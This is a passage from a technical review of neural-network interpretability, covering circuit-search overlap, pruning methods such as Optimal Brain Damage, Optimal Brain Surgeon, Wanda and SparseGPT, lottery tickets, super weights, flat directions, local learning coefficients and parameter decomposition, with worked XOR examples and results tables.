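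The circuits appeared to specialise. Those for rare words were larger in all but the smallest model, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, the average overlap was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them.

To test the apparent specialisation, Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five conditions, added those found in only one band, and measured the improvement on every band. Specialised connections should have helped mainly on their own band, but the average improvement on the other bands was 81% to 97% as large as on their own. In the largest model, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the connections' own band and 0.733 on the others.

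The connections common to all five conditions often could not reproduce the full circuits' accuracy by themselves. In the largest model, they retained only 14% of it. But adding the connections that appeared in three or four conditions recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model except the smallest. A strict intersection can make a shared mechanism look smaller than it is. If a step has two equally good routes and each search keeps one at random, the intersection will probably contain neither.

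Repeated searches on the same band also found different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits performed about equally well on one another's test data. Makou and colleagues recommend running a search several times and keeping the connections that most runs select.

They also checked that their method could detect different mechanisms. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six models, separate deletions confirmed that these two rules depended on different components. Circuits for the two rules had an average overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

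The comparison depended on testing only the selected connections. Many researchers select connections but then keep every outgoing connection from the components involved when they test the circuit. When Makou and colleagues did this with the connections common to all five conditions, accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.85. The test had restored connections that the search removed, so this method can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect.

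In a smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement, circuits with different connections also worked across frequency bands. But both experiments used Pythia models and mainly varied how common the words were, which is unlikely to require a different method of copying or agreement. Larger changes to a task can produce circuits that are not interchangeable. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of task variants and reports that circuits transferred in only one direction for 86 of them. Transfer failed in both directions for some pairs, including variants of the two-names task in all three models tested.

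A shared core may also contain components that are not specific to the task. In a case study of Llama-3.2-3B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reports that circuits for six different tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLPs. Two circuits can therefore overlap because both include the model's general-purpose components, even if they use them differently.

### Are the circuits independent?

Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why searches can return different circuits. The search may be unstable, several selections of connections may adequately describe one mechanism, or the model may contain several independent pathways. They found direct evidence for the first two. Their results are compatible with independent pathways but do not demonstrate them, and the researchers suggest deleting several circuits to test for them.

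The two GPT-2 circuits with 96 connections in common allow a partial test. Deleting the first circuit from the full model left 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections in place, along with about 30,000 others. Accuracy fell to 46.2%, slightly below guessing, although the second circuit should still have been able to do the task if the two were independent. Deleting the second circuit instead of the first reduced accuracy to 45.8%.

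Both circuits may depend on some of the 96 connections they share. Alternatively, the 30,000 other connections may interfere with the surviving circuit, which worked alone only when those connections were set to zero. In either case, neither circuit acts as a backup for the other inside GPT-2. DiscoGP is also poorly suited to finding backups, because it selects circuits whose removal breaks the model, and removing one of two independent circuits would leave the model working.

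## What does pruning show about unused parameters?

Pruning keeps the parts of a model that are enough for everything its loss measures, not just for one task as in a circuit search. An engineer decides how much the loss may rise, then deletes as many weights or neurons as possible within that limit. A pruned weight was not necessarily unused, because it may have reduced the loss slightly.

Whether parameters count as unused depends as much on how error is measured as on how much of it is allowed. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, halved the number of parameters in a network that recognised handwritten digits by removing a whole layer. The average squared error rose tenfold on the training examples and by 50% on new ones, yet the network misclassified fewer of the new digits. The layer was therefore worth keeping to reduce squared error, but not to get more correct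 answers.

### Scoring a deletion by curvature

Instead of deleting every weight in turn, Le Cun and colleagues estimate the damage from the shape of the loss surface. If the weights change by small amounts δwᵢ, the loss changes by about

δE = Σ gᵢδwᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδwᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδwᵢδwⱼ,

where the last sum runs over pairs of different weights. Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss along weight i, hᵢᵢ is its curvature, and hᵢⱼ describes how two weights interact. The table of all the h's is called the Hessian, H. At a minimum the slopes are zero, so the first sum vanishes. Optimal Brain Damage also ignores the interactions. Deleting weight k changes it by −wₖ, which gives it the score

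½hₖₖwₖ².

Hassibi and Stork (1993), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, keep the interactions and let the other weights move. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, finds the smallest possible rise in the loss when weight q has to end at zero. The score and the accompanying change to all the weights are

L = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq) and δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) · (column q of H⁻¹),

where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. The first method estimates the damage from bare removal, and the second estimates it for compensated removal. *S³* (2026) extends both to blocks of weights, such as all the weights of one neuron. The block version of Optimal Brain Damage simply adds up the individual scores.

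### Both formulas on a duplicated neuron

In this example, the XOR network's two OR copies have outgoing weights of 12 and 8, and its AND neuron has an outgoing weight of −20. The loss is half the average squared change in the logit over the four inputs. Each entry of its Hessian with respect to these three weights is the average product of two neurons' outputs. Both copies output 1 on three of the four inputs, so all the entries that involve only the copies are 0.75.

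This Hessian has no inverse, because moving weight from one copy to the other changes nothing. Hassibi and Stork avoid this by adding a small constant to each diagonal entry, which amounts to a slight penalty on large changes. A constant of 0.0001 gives the following scores.

| Weight deleted | Optimal Brain Damage | Optimal Brain Surgeon | Other OR copy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR copy, 12 | 54 | 0.014 | 19.998 |
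| OR copy, 8 | 24 | 0.006 | 19.998 |
| AND, −20 | 50 | 33 | – |

Optimal Brain Damage ranks one of the duplicate neurons as more important than the AND neuron, even though the AND neuron has no substitute. Optimal Brain Surgeon scores both duplicates near zero and, when one is deleted, adds its weight to the other. If the two weights are equal, this doubles the remaining weight, which is the same change the experimenters made by hand to repair their trained XOR network.

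The first method correctly scores the loss from deleting each copy alone, which is 54 for the copy with weight 12. The two scores add up to 78, but deleting both copies causes a loss of ½ · 0.75 · 20² = 150. The difference of 72 is the interaction term, which the method ignores. Le Cun and colleagues saw a similar gap in a digit-recognition network with 2,578 parameters. The predicted loss matched the actual loss for about the first 800 deletions, after which the actual loss rose faster, partly because of the ignored interactions.

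Optimal Brain Surgeon gives both copies near-zero scores, but each score holds only while the other copy is present. Deleting one copy raises the other's score to about 100, so the method has to recompute the scores after every deletion. *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026) uses the scores to rank connections once and removes the lowest in a single pass. In the XOR example, removing two weights this way would delete both copies.

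Hassibi and Stork tested the methods on a trained two-neuron XOR network with nine weights, which has little redundancy. Deleting the smallest weight, or the one with the lowest Optimal Brain Damage score, left a network that could not learn XOR even with retraining. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight, adjusted the rest and kept the error at zero. When they repeated the training from other starting points, the simpler methods sometimes deleted the correct weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time.

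### Does pruning uncover a circuit or make one?

If a pruned network still works with its remaining weights unchanged, it is a sub-circuit of the trained network. The case is less clear when a formula adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removal. For example, merging two copies of an OR neuron gives a neuron with a new weight, but it computes what the two copies computed together. Success after retraining is the weakest evidence that the trained network contained the sub-circuit, as the XOR examples showed.

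Le Cun and colleagues deleted about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, from the digit network with almost no loss of performance after retraining. Without retraining, the error rose after far fewer deletions. About 1,000 parameters are therefore enough for the task, but the higher error before retraining suggests that the original network used more than those 1,000.

Pruning comes closer to uncovering an existing sub-circuit in Hassibi and Stork's results on the MONK's problems, three small tests of learning logical rules. Hassibi and Stork cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 without retraining, at the same accuracy. But their formula adjusted the remaining weights at every step, and after dozens of deletions those small adjustments can add up to a different mechanism.

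### Lottery tickets

Small networks trained from fresh random weights usually did worse than networks that were pruned and retrained. Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, published in 2019, offers an explanation. It proposes that a large network with random initial weights contains a sub-network, called a winning ticket, that can match the full network's accuracy when trained alone in at most the same number of steps.

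Frankle and Carbin used the same search as on XOR for several networks that classified handwritten digits or small photographs, except that they deleted the smallest individual weights instead of whole neurons. They found winning tickets with less than 10–20% of the original weights. Somewhat larger tickets learned faster than the full network and reached higher accuracy on new images.

Later work changed the claim in two ways. In a thesis on typical vision networks, Frankle reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training rather than their initial values, so some training of the full network came first. The tickets also depended on their starting weights as well as their pattern of connections.

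Part of that dependence comes from the arbitrary order of neurons. Neuron 5 in one random network does not correspond to neuron 5 in another, so a pattern that suits the first network will usually keep the wrong connections in the second. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) reordered the pattern to match the new network's neurons before training. In tests on three image collections, the reordered pattern gave significantly better accuracy on new images than the original.

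Like the surviving XOR pairs, winning tickets are retrained, so they are weak evidence about which weights the fully trained network uses.

### Working sub-networks in random weights

A stronger version of the hypothesis holds that a large enough network with random weights already contains, without any training, a sub-network that closely approximates any given smaller network. Malach and colleagues proved a version of this in 2020, and Pensia and colleagues soon showed that the random network needs to be only moderately larger than the target. Their proof relies on the subset-sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total.

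1. Suppose the small network multiplies a positive input x by a weight w. Give the random network n ReLU neurons with positive incoming weights aᵢ and outgoing weights vᵢ. Neuron i contributes vᵢaᵢx, so a group of surviving neurons multiplies x by the sum of their products vᵢaᵢ.
2. We now need a subset of the n random products that adds up to nearly w. With products of 0.62, −0.35, 0.17, −0.81 and 0.44 and a target of 0.25, no single product is very close, but 0.62 − 0.81 + 0.44 = 0.25.
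3. The number of subsets is 2ⁿ, while the range of their sums grows only in proportion to n, so the sums soon crowd together. For a suitable spread of random products, a number proportional to log(1/ε) is enough to reach every target in a fixed range to within ε, with high probability.
4. A second group of neurons, with negative incoming weights, handles negative inputs in the same way.
5. Repeat this for every weight in the small network. The errors accumulate, so each weight needs a smaller ε, but a thousandfold smaller ε adds only a fixed number of neurons per weight.

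The random network has twice as many layers as the target, and each layer is wider by a logarithmic factor. Every weight left after pruning keeps its random value.

Finding a working sub-circuit therefore does not prove that training created it. The search itself may have created it, because there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which of n connections to keep, and a search guided by the correct answers can fit the task through that choice alone. This objection applies especially to circuit searches that train a switch for every connection in a language model.

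A simple control is to run the same search on a copy of the model with random weights. If the trained model yields a much smaller or more accurate circuit, training must have contributed something. The theorem also applies only when the network has many spare parameters. A random XOR network with three hidden neurons has few subsets of neurons, so a working pair found after training is more likely to be a product of training.

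### How much of a language model can go?

Retraining a language model takes a lot of compute, so the best-known pruning methods avoid it. They treat each layer separately and try to preserve its output. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced one such method, Wanda, in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. Wanda scores each weight by its size times the size of its input, and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. When error is measured as the squared change in a layer's output, this score ranks the weights feeding one output in the same order as Optimal Brain Damage, because the curvature for each weight is the average square of its input. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion, as Optimal Brain Surgeon does.

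*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with and without retraining. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for LLaMA-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The intact model scores 5.47. BEST, the paper's own method, deletes weights gradually during retraining using a second-order score. A dash means the calculation broke down.

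| Weights deleted | Smallest weights | Wanda | SparseGPT | Smallest weights, retrained | SparseGPT, retrained | BEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 44,000 | 69.9 | 26.0 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.5 |
| 90% | – | 9,313 | 1,514 | 13.2 | 13.4 | 11.6 |
| 95% | 170,000 | 14,000 | 5,619 | 20.5 | 18.8 | 13.5 |
| 99% | – | 640,000 | – | 50.4 | 35.5 | 19.7 |

At 70% sparsity, deleting the smallest weights breaks the model, while SparseGPT leaves it damaged but working. After retraining, the two pruned models perform equally well. Perplexity after retraining is therefore almost no guide to how well the surviving weights worked together beforehand. Retraining used only 524 million tokens, less than 0.03% of the two trillion in LLaMA-2's original training, so the surviving weights must have retained a great deal from that training.

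Perplexity also understates what the model loses. Jang and colleagues report that their pruned models did worse on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on open-ended factual questions, particularly when sparsity (the share of weights deleted) was extreme. On easy science questions, where guessing gives about 25%, their pruned version of Qwen3-8B scored 76% at 70% sparsity, 51% at 95% and 42% at 99%. Their pruned models only narrowly beat ordinary small models with a similar number of parameters.

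Deleting whole units damages a model more than deleting scattered weights, but it makes the model easier to speed up on ordinary hardware. SliceGPT rotates the residual stream and then removes some of its dimensions, along with every weight attached to them. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing 30% with SliceGPT lowered Phi-3 Medium's average accuracy on seven tests from 73% to 62%. The model kept 79% of its advantage over guessing on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations, but only 56% on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

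### When a pruned model cannot stop

A drop in accuracy after pruning does not necessarily mean the deleted weights stored the missing ability. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. They tested one pruned seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems it had solved before pruning.

| Weights deleted | Correct | Never finished | Finished with a wrong answer |
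|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.7% | 3.8% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 77.8% | 16.8% | 5.4% |

In almost all the additional failures, the model reached its output limit without giving a final answer. At 60% sparsity, 41% of these unfinished attempts already contained the right answer, typically about an eighth of the way through, after which the model repeated itself. Quadrupling the limit made little difference to accuracy.

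The pruned model could still detect where to stop. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it the intact model's complete reasoning, it assigned the stop marker a probability of 92%. At 70% sparsity this fell to 4%, so heavier pruning damaged the stopping signal as well. The researchers also found a direction in the residual stream that separated attempts that ended from attempts that looped. Adding this direction at inference improved accuracy in six models without changing any weights. Much of the reasoning ability had survived pruning, but a test that counted only final answers would have recorded it as lost.

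### Single weights that ruin a model

A language model can lose billions of weights and still work, but some models fail if one particular weight is removed. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one such weight in Llama-7B, which they call the super weight, to zero. They compared this with deleting 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger.

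| | Average accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Without the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Without 7,000 other large weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |

The super weight is in the second half of an early MLP and multiplies an unusually large input. This produces an enormous value in one position of the residual stream, which persists through later layers whatever the prompt. Removing the weight makes the model more likely to predict very common words. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with a probability of 81%, while the model without the weight predicts "the". Restoring the enormous value without restoring the weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect the model in other ways.

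Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by deleting weights at the positions Yu and colleagues published. In five other models, they deleted weights chosen for their size and saw no effect. They conclude that the collapse is not universal, but size is a poor way to find a super weight, so the search may have missed some in those models. The measured damage again depends on the test. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose from 9.6 to 42,024, but accuracy on easy science questions fell only from 73% to 61%.

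Even a super weight is indispensable only if it is deleted and nothing else is adjusted. *Superweight surgery* reports a small experiment on OLMo-1B in which deleting a super weight raised perplexity from 17 to 2,884. The researcher then froze the rest of the model and trained a correction to the row of weights that had contained it, which brought perplexity down to 25. The correction spread the repair across many weights in the row rather than restoring the deleted value, and keeping only its 16 largest entries worked much worse. Other weights could therefore replace the super weight after training, although they did not compensate for it when it was first deleted.

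### Can training concentrate a computation?

Training sometimes concentrates a computation in a few neurons without any pruning. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with 1,000 ReLU neurons on parity, which extends XOR to more inputs. Each example was a list of 40 values of +1 or −1, and the correct answer was the product of three of them. The networks had to learn from 1,000 examples which three values mattered.

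In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, the networks at first learned the training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. Much later, accuracy on new examples jumped to 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking. To find which neurons determined the predictions, the researchers ranked them by the size of their incoming weights and deleted the smallest for as long as no prediction changed. Before the jump, a large part of the network was needed to keep the predictions the same. Afterwards, six neurons were enough in three of the five runs and eight in the other two.

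The neurons that came to determine the network's output did not stand out for most of training. Shortly before the jump, their weights began to grow rapidly while weight decay shrank those of the other neurons. Merrill and colleagues describe this as a competition between a dense sub-network that fits the training examples and a sparse one that computes parity.

They suspect that the eight-neuron version uses one neuron for each of the 2³ patterns of three inputs, and they give a construction that needs only six. A network with four neurons can also compute the function, but none of the runs produced one. After training, more than 99% of the neurons could be removed, but what remained was not the smallest possible network. Ranking neurons by weight size could also have missed a smaller working subset.

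Language models do not become this concentrated under ordinary training, so Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) enforced sparsity. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, while holding everything outside the circuit at its average value.

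At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Part of this gap may come from how connections are counted. The search deletes neurons and similar units, and every nonzero weight between those that remain counts as a connection. Almost no weight in an ordinary model is exactly zero, so even negligible weights are counted.

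The individual circuits are better evidence that the computation became more compact. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another identifies which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Deleting the circuits severely damaged the model's performance on their tasks, so the rest of the model could not fully replace them.

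Pruning left some redundant units in the circuit that counts nested brackets. Gao and colleagues merged them by hand and rescaled the one they kept, which their search could not do because it only deletes units. They warn that merging can hide real differences between units, though they think the redundancy in this case was harmless.

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Many of their neurons died during training. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Larger models improved on both counts, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

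The researchers do not expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of dense ones, so they also tried using a sparse model to study an existing dense model. They trained the two together, with translators between their layers, and altered the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string. When they translated that change into the dense model, it became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark.

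## Can free directions in weight space replace the idea of an unused neuron?

Pruning methods and circuit searches delete parts built into a network's design, such as weights, neurons and attention heads. A trained network may also be free to change in ways that involve several parts at once. *investigating basin volume with xor networks* deletes neurons partly to test whether this is a good way to understand "free parameters", the ones a network does not use. Its repaired network gives a reason to doubt this, because deleting either of two duplicated neurons caused errors, yet weight could be moved from one to the other with almost no effect.

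### Flat directions and the Hessian

A basin is a low region of the loss landscape around a minimum. A flat direction is one in which the weights can move without changing the loss. *Broad basins and data compression* (2022) connects flat directions with unused parameters. If a network stores what it has learned in few weights, the others should be free to vary, so the zero-loss region around the solution should have many dimensions. Subtracting its dimension from the total number of parameters gives the number in use.

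The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss used in Optimal Brain Damage, gives a quick estimate of which directions are free. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along a set of perpendicular directions. Moving a distance t in a direction with eigenvalue h raises the loss by about ½ht², so a zero eigenvalue suggests a flat direction.

On XOR, this estimate depends more on the number of inputs than on the circuit. If a network reproduces the four target logits exactly and the loss is squared error, each input adds at most one to the Hessian's rank, so the Hessian has at most four nonzero eigenvalues. A network with two hidden neurons has nine parameters and therefore at least five zero eigenvalues, even though it needs both neurons. A network with three hidden neurons has 13 parameters and at least nine zero eigenvalues. By this estimate, a network of any width uses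 at most four parameters.

Many of these free directions change the network's output on other inputs. A reader commenting on *Broad basins and data compression* suggests separating directions that leave the function unchanged from those that change it but keep the same loss.

The post also reports training XOR networks of several widths from 150 random starts each and counting the near-zero eigenvalues. The counts spread fairly symmetrically around a value slightly below the maximum possible, and fewer runs reached the maximum as the networks got wider. Most runs had been expected to reach it, because regions with more dimensions should attract more starting points.

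### An idle neuron and a duplicated pair

Suppose the training data include enough different inputs to determine the whole function. A network with two sigmoid hidden neurons and nine parameters then has no flat directions. A third hidden neuron adds two incoming weights, a bias and an outgoing weight, and we again assume a perfect fit under squared error. In *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019) analyse several ways to add neurons without changing the function. Two of them give very different flat directions.

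In the first, the new neuron is idle because its outgoing weight is zero. Its incoming weights and bias can take any values, which gives three exactly flat directions. The outgoing weight is not free, because moving it by t adds t times the neuron's output to the logit and raises the loss in proportion to t².

In the second, the new neuron duplicates an existing one, and the two share its outgoing weight v. Weight can pass from one copy to the other, which is one exactly flat direction. We can also pull the copies apart. If they share v equally and we shift their biases by +t and −t, their joint contribution becomes

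(v/2)·[σ(z + t) + σ(z − t)] ≈ v·σ(z) + (v/2)·t²·σ″(z),

where σ″ is the second derivative of the sigmoid. The changes proportional to t cancel. The output changes only in proportion to t², so the squared error grows like t⁴. Shifting either incoming weight in opposite directions has the same effect, so there are three directions of this kind. The Hessian cannot distinguish them from exactly flat ones, because t⁴ has no curvature at zero.

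| | Idle neuron | Duplicated pair |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly flat directions | 3 | 1 |
| Directions flat only to second order | 0 | 3 |
| Zero eigenvalues of the Hessian | 3 | 4 |
| A neuron passes bare removal | yes | no |
| A neuron passes compensated removal | yes | yes |

The duplicated pair has more zero eigenvalues than the other network but fewer exactly flat directions. It also shows that a network can have free directions even if none of its neurons passes bare removal. Neither count gives the number of spare neurons, since both networks have exactly one more neuron than they need. The number of free directions per spare neuron also depends on the neighbouring layers. If the layer feeds 1,000 neurons instead of one, the duplicated neurons can shift outgoing weight between them separately for each of the 1,000, so the pair has 1,000 exactly flat directions.

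ReLU networks differ because a ReLU is linear on either side of its bend. Moving two copies of a neuron slightly apart therefore doesn't change the network's output on the training inputs, unless one of those inputs lies exactly at the bend. If none does, all four extra parameters are free on the training data. Every ReLU neuron also has a flat direction from the rescaling symmetry, whether or not the network needs the neuron.

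Fukumizu and colleagues tested one consequence of the difference. They fitted ten noisy data points exactly with networks of five hidden neurons, added spare neurons that contributed nothing, and then disturbed all the weights slightly. The error on new data grew with the number of spare neurons in tanh networks but not in ReLU networks.

A network can have free directions in weight space even when it needs all its parts. *Hessian and basin volume* gives the hypothetical example of a network that identifies fruit and judges its ripeness. One module measures the average colour, and a second uses this measurement for both tasks. The first module can express colour in many coordinate systems, provided the second adjusts to match, so the weights can vary even though the network needs both modules. The smallest deep ReLU networks with continuous freedom are proven cases of free directions without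 spare parts.

### Volume and the local learning coefficient

Counting flat directions treats all other directions alike, although weights can move much further along a gentle slope than a steep one for the same increase in loss. The volume of nearby weight space with a loss within ε of the minimum takes this difference into account. For small ε, this volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, apart from logarithmic factors. The exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient, and a lower value means that the volume shrinks more slowly as ε falls.

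If the loss grows like t² in some direction, it stays below ε only while |t| is below ε^½, so the direction adds ½ to λ. A direction in which the loss grows like t⁴ adds ¼, and an exactly flat direction adds nothing. The nine parameters of the two-neuron network contribute 4.5. An idle neuron raises this to 5, because only its outgoing weight is constrained. A duplicated pair raises it to 4.5 + 3·¼ = 5.25, because the loss grows like t⁴ in three of the added directions. If the loss grew like t² in all 13 directions, λ would be 6.5. The network with the idle neuron is therefore slightly simpler as measured by λ, although the duplicated pair has more free directions according to the Hessian.

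Directions do not always contribute separately like this. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives the general definition. We change coordinates until the loss becomes a product of powers u₁^k₁·u₂^k₂·…, and record the factor u₁^h₁·u₂^h₂·… by which the change stretches volume. The coefficient λ is the smallest value of (hᵢ + 1)/kᵢ. Suppose a spare neuron has one incoming weight w and an outgoing weight v, both zero, and the loss near that point is v²w². Moving either weight alone leaves the loss unchanged, but moving both together raises it. Every entry of the Hessian is zero at that point, so both directions appear flat, but the definition gives λ = ½.

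Kurumadani studies networks with many spare neurons and derives two bounds on the coefficient, one from spare neurons whose weights are all zero and one from spare neurons that copy a needed neuron's incoming weights but have zero outgoing weight. For tanh networks with one input, one output and no biases, the smaller of the two bounds equals the exact coefficient. Copies give the smaller bound for up to eight spare neurons, and zeroed neurons give it for ten or more. Ten spare neurons have 20 weights, which would add 10 to the coefficient if the loss curved normally in every direction, but they add only about 1.6.

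The coefficient can rise when an unused part of a network comes into use. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) examines a network that compresses six features into two dimensions. The weights for five features form a pentagon in one solution, and the weights for all six form a hexagon in another. Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon fixes two weights and a bias that had been free, so the coefficient rises from 7 to 8.5, while the loss falls from 0.069 to 0.048.

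Researchers have worked out λ exactly for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear activation function, but have to estimate it for most other large networks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduces an estimator and applies it to image models, language models and linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the volume under a Gaussian or uniform distribution over the weights, and interprets its negative logarithm as the network's information content. Both methods produce a single number for a solution. If that number is lower than the parameter count suggests, the network has slack somewhere, but the number does not identify the neurons responsible.

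### When extra freedom means a removable neuron

In one family of networks, having extra free directions in weight space is provably equivalent to having removable neurons. *Singular Learning and Occam's Razor in Deep Monomial Networks* (Kohn, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) studies networks without biases whose activation function is a power, f(z) = zʳ. The paper calls a neuron inactive if all its incoming or all its outgoing weights are zero, and redundant if its incoming weights are a multiple of those of another neuron in the same layer. An inactive neuron passes bare removal. A redundant neuron passes compensated removal because, if its incoming weights are c times the other neuron's, we can delete it and add cʳ times its outgoing weights to the other's.

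Rescaling gives every hidden neuron in these networks one free direction. Kohn and colleagues prove that, when r is large enough, a network has additional directions that leave its function unchanged to first order if and only if at least one neuron is inactive or redundant.

Inactive and redundant neurons clearly create additional freedom, and the hard part is showing that nothing else does. Each neuron in the last hidden layer outputs pʳ for some polynomial p of the inputs. A small change to the earlier weights changes this output by a multiple of pʳ⁻¹h, where h is another polynomial. In a free direction, these changes and those from the outgoing weights must add up to zero. Mason's theorem limits how polynomials with many repeated factors can do this. For large r, it rules out a zero sum unless each h involved is a multiple of its p, which leaves only rescaling.

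The theorem needs a very large power r. If the widest layer after the input has D neurons and the network has L layers of weights, r must exceed 9·(D(D − 1))^(L−1). For one hidden layer of three neurons and a single output, r must be at least 55, and a second such layer raises the minimum to 325. Practical networks don't use activations like z⁵⁵. Kohn and colleagues warn that the equivalence might fail for ReLU, and the implication that matters here, from free directions to removable neurons, does fail in the smallest deep ReLU networks with extra freedom.

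They offer the theorem as a partial explanation of why training favours simple functions, since theory predicts a preference for solutions with low learning coefficients. But the theorem only locates the special solutions, and does not show how often training reaches them. Other special points may lack this advantage. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proves that at certain singular points of polynomial networks, which do not come from a smaller architecture, the coefficient is the same as at an ordinary point.

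### Writing the weights as a sum of components

A flat direction is one along which the weights can change without affecting the loss over a whole dataset. In a language model, though, most weights probably matter on some inputs and not on others. Parameter decomposition is a family of methods for finding which directions in weight space a network needs on each input.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the first version in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025). They treat all the weights as one long vector and split it into component vectors that must add up to the original. As few components as possible should reproduce the network's output on any one input, and each should be simple, meaning that it spans few layers and few independent directions within a layer. The method uses gradients to estimate which components matter on an input, keeps a fixed number of them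 and trains their sum to match the original output. It recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models, but every component took as much memory as the whole network, and the researchers had to choose the number of active components in advance.

Five months later, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced these large components with rank-one matrices called subcomponents. Each subcomponent reads one direction of a layer's input and writes to one direction of its output. A helper network predicts how important each subcomponent is on each input, from 0 to 1. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, and training requires the output to stay the same. A penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

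This means we no longer have to decide which of the duplicated OR neurons is spare, because the pair appears as one mechanism. If we store the bias as an extra weight, both copies have the same row of incoming weights, (20, 20, −10). A single rank-one subcomponent can read that pattern and write it to both neurons. Another can read the two neurons with weights 12 and 8 and write to the output.

### Removable in any combination

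A subcomponent counts as unimportant on an input only if it and any combination of the other unimportant subcomponents can be fully or partly removed without changing the network's output. Two components that cancel each other, as in the toy model that combined six components by XOR, both count as important because removing only one changes the output.

The rule also excludes fake decompositions that act as lookup tables. Such a decomposition has one component for each training input, which produces the right output on that input alone, and a final component that makes the total equal the original weights. It would pass a test that removed all the unimportant components at once, but it fails when some of them remain, because the components made for other inputs interfere.

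Random ablation seldom finds the worst combination, so Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, added an adversarial search for the permitted ablation that does the most damage. They used it to decompose a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, leaving out its embedding matrices. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allotted, 9,972 were ever measurably important. The others are spare capacity in the decomposition, not unused parts of the model. On average, the model needed 205 subcomponents at each position in a text, about 2% of the 9,972.

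With only the important subcomponents switched on, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The any-combination rule also held only partly. The table shows the KL divergence from the original model's output (zero means identical predictions) as the adversary searched for longer.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
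| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents make the model's predictions much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness, but not complete robustness, because an adversary can add up tiny disturbances from thousands of inactive parts. They haven't settled how much is enough. Whether a subcomponent counts as unimportant therefore depends on a tolerance, as it did for sub-circuits of neurons.

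### A model that copies by two routes

The any-combination rule does not solve the problem of backups. In the hand-built network with three XOR copies, each with an outgoing weight of 20, one copy alone produces a logit of 10 on the mixed inputs, which gives the correct answer a probability above 0.9999. A decomposition that has to preserve probabilities can therefore mark one copy as important and the other two as unimportant. Removing any part of those two, in any combination, leaves the probability almost unchanged, so the decomposition passes every test even though it omits two active mechanisms.

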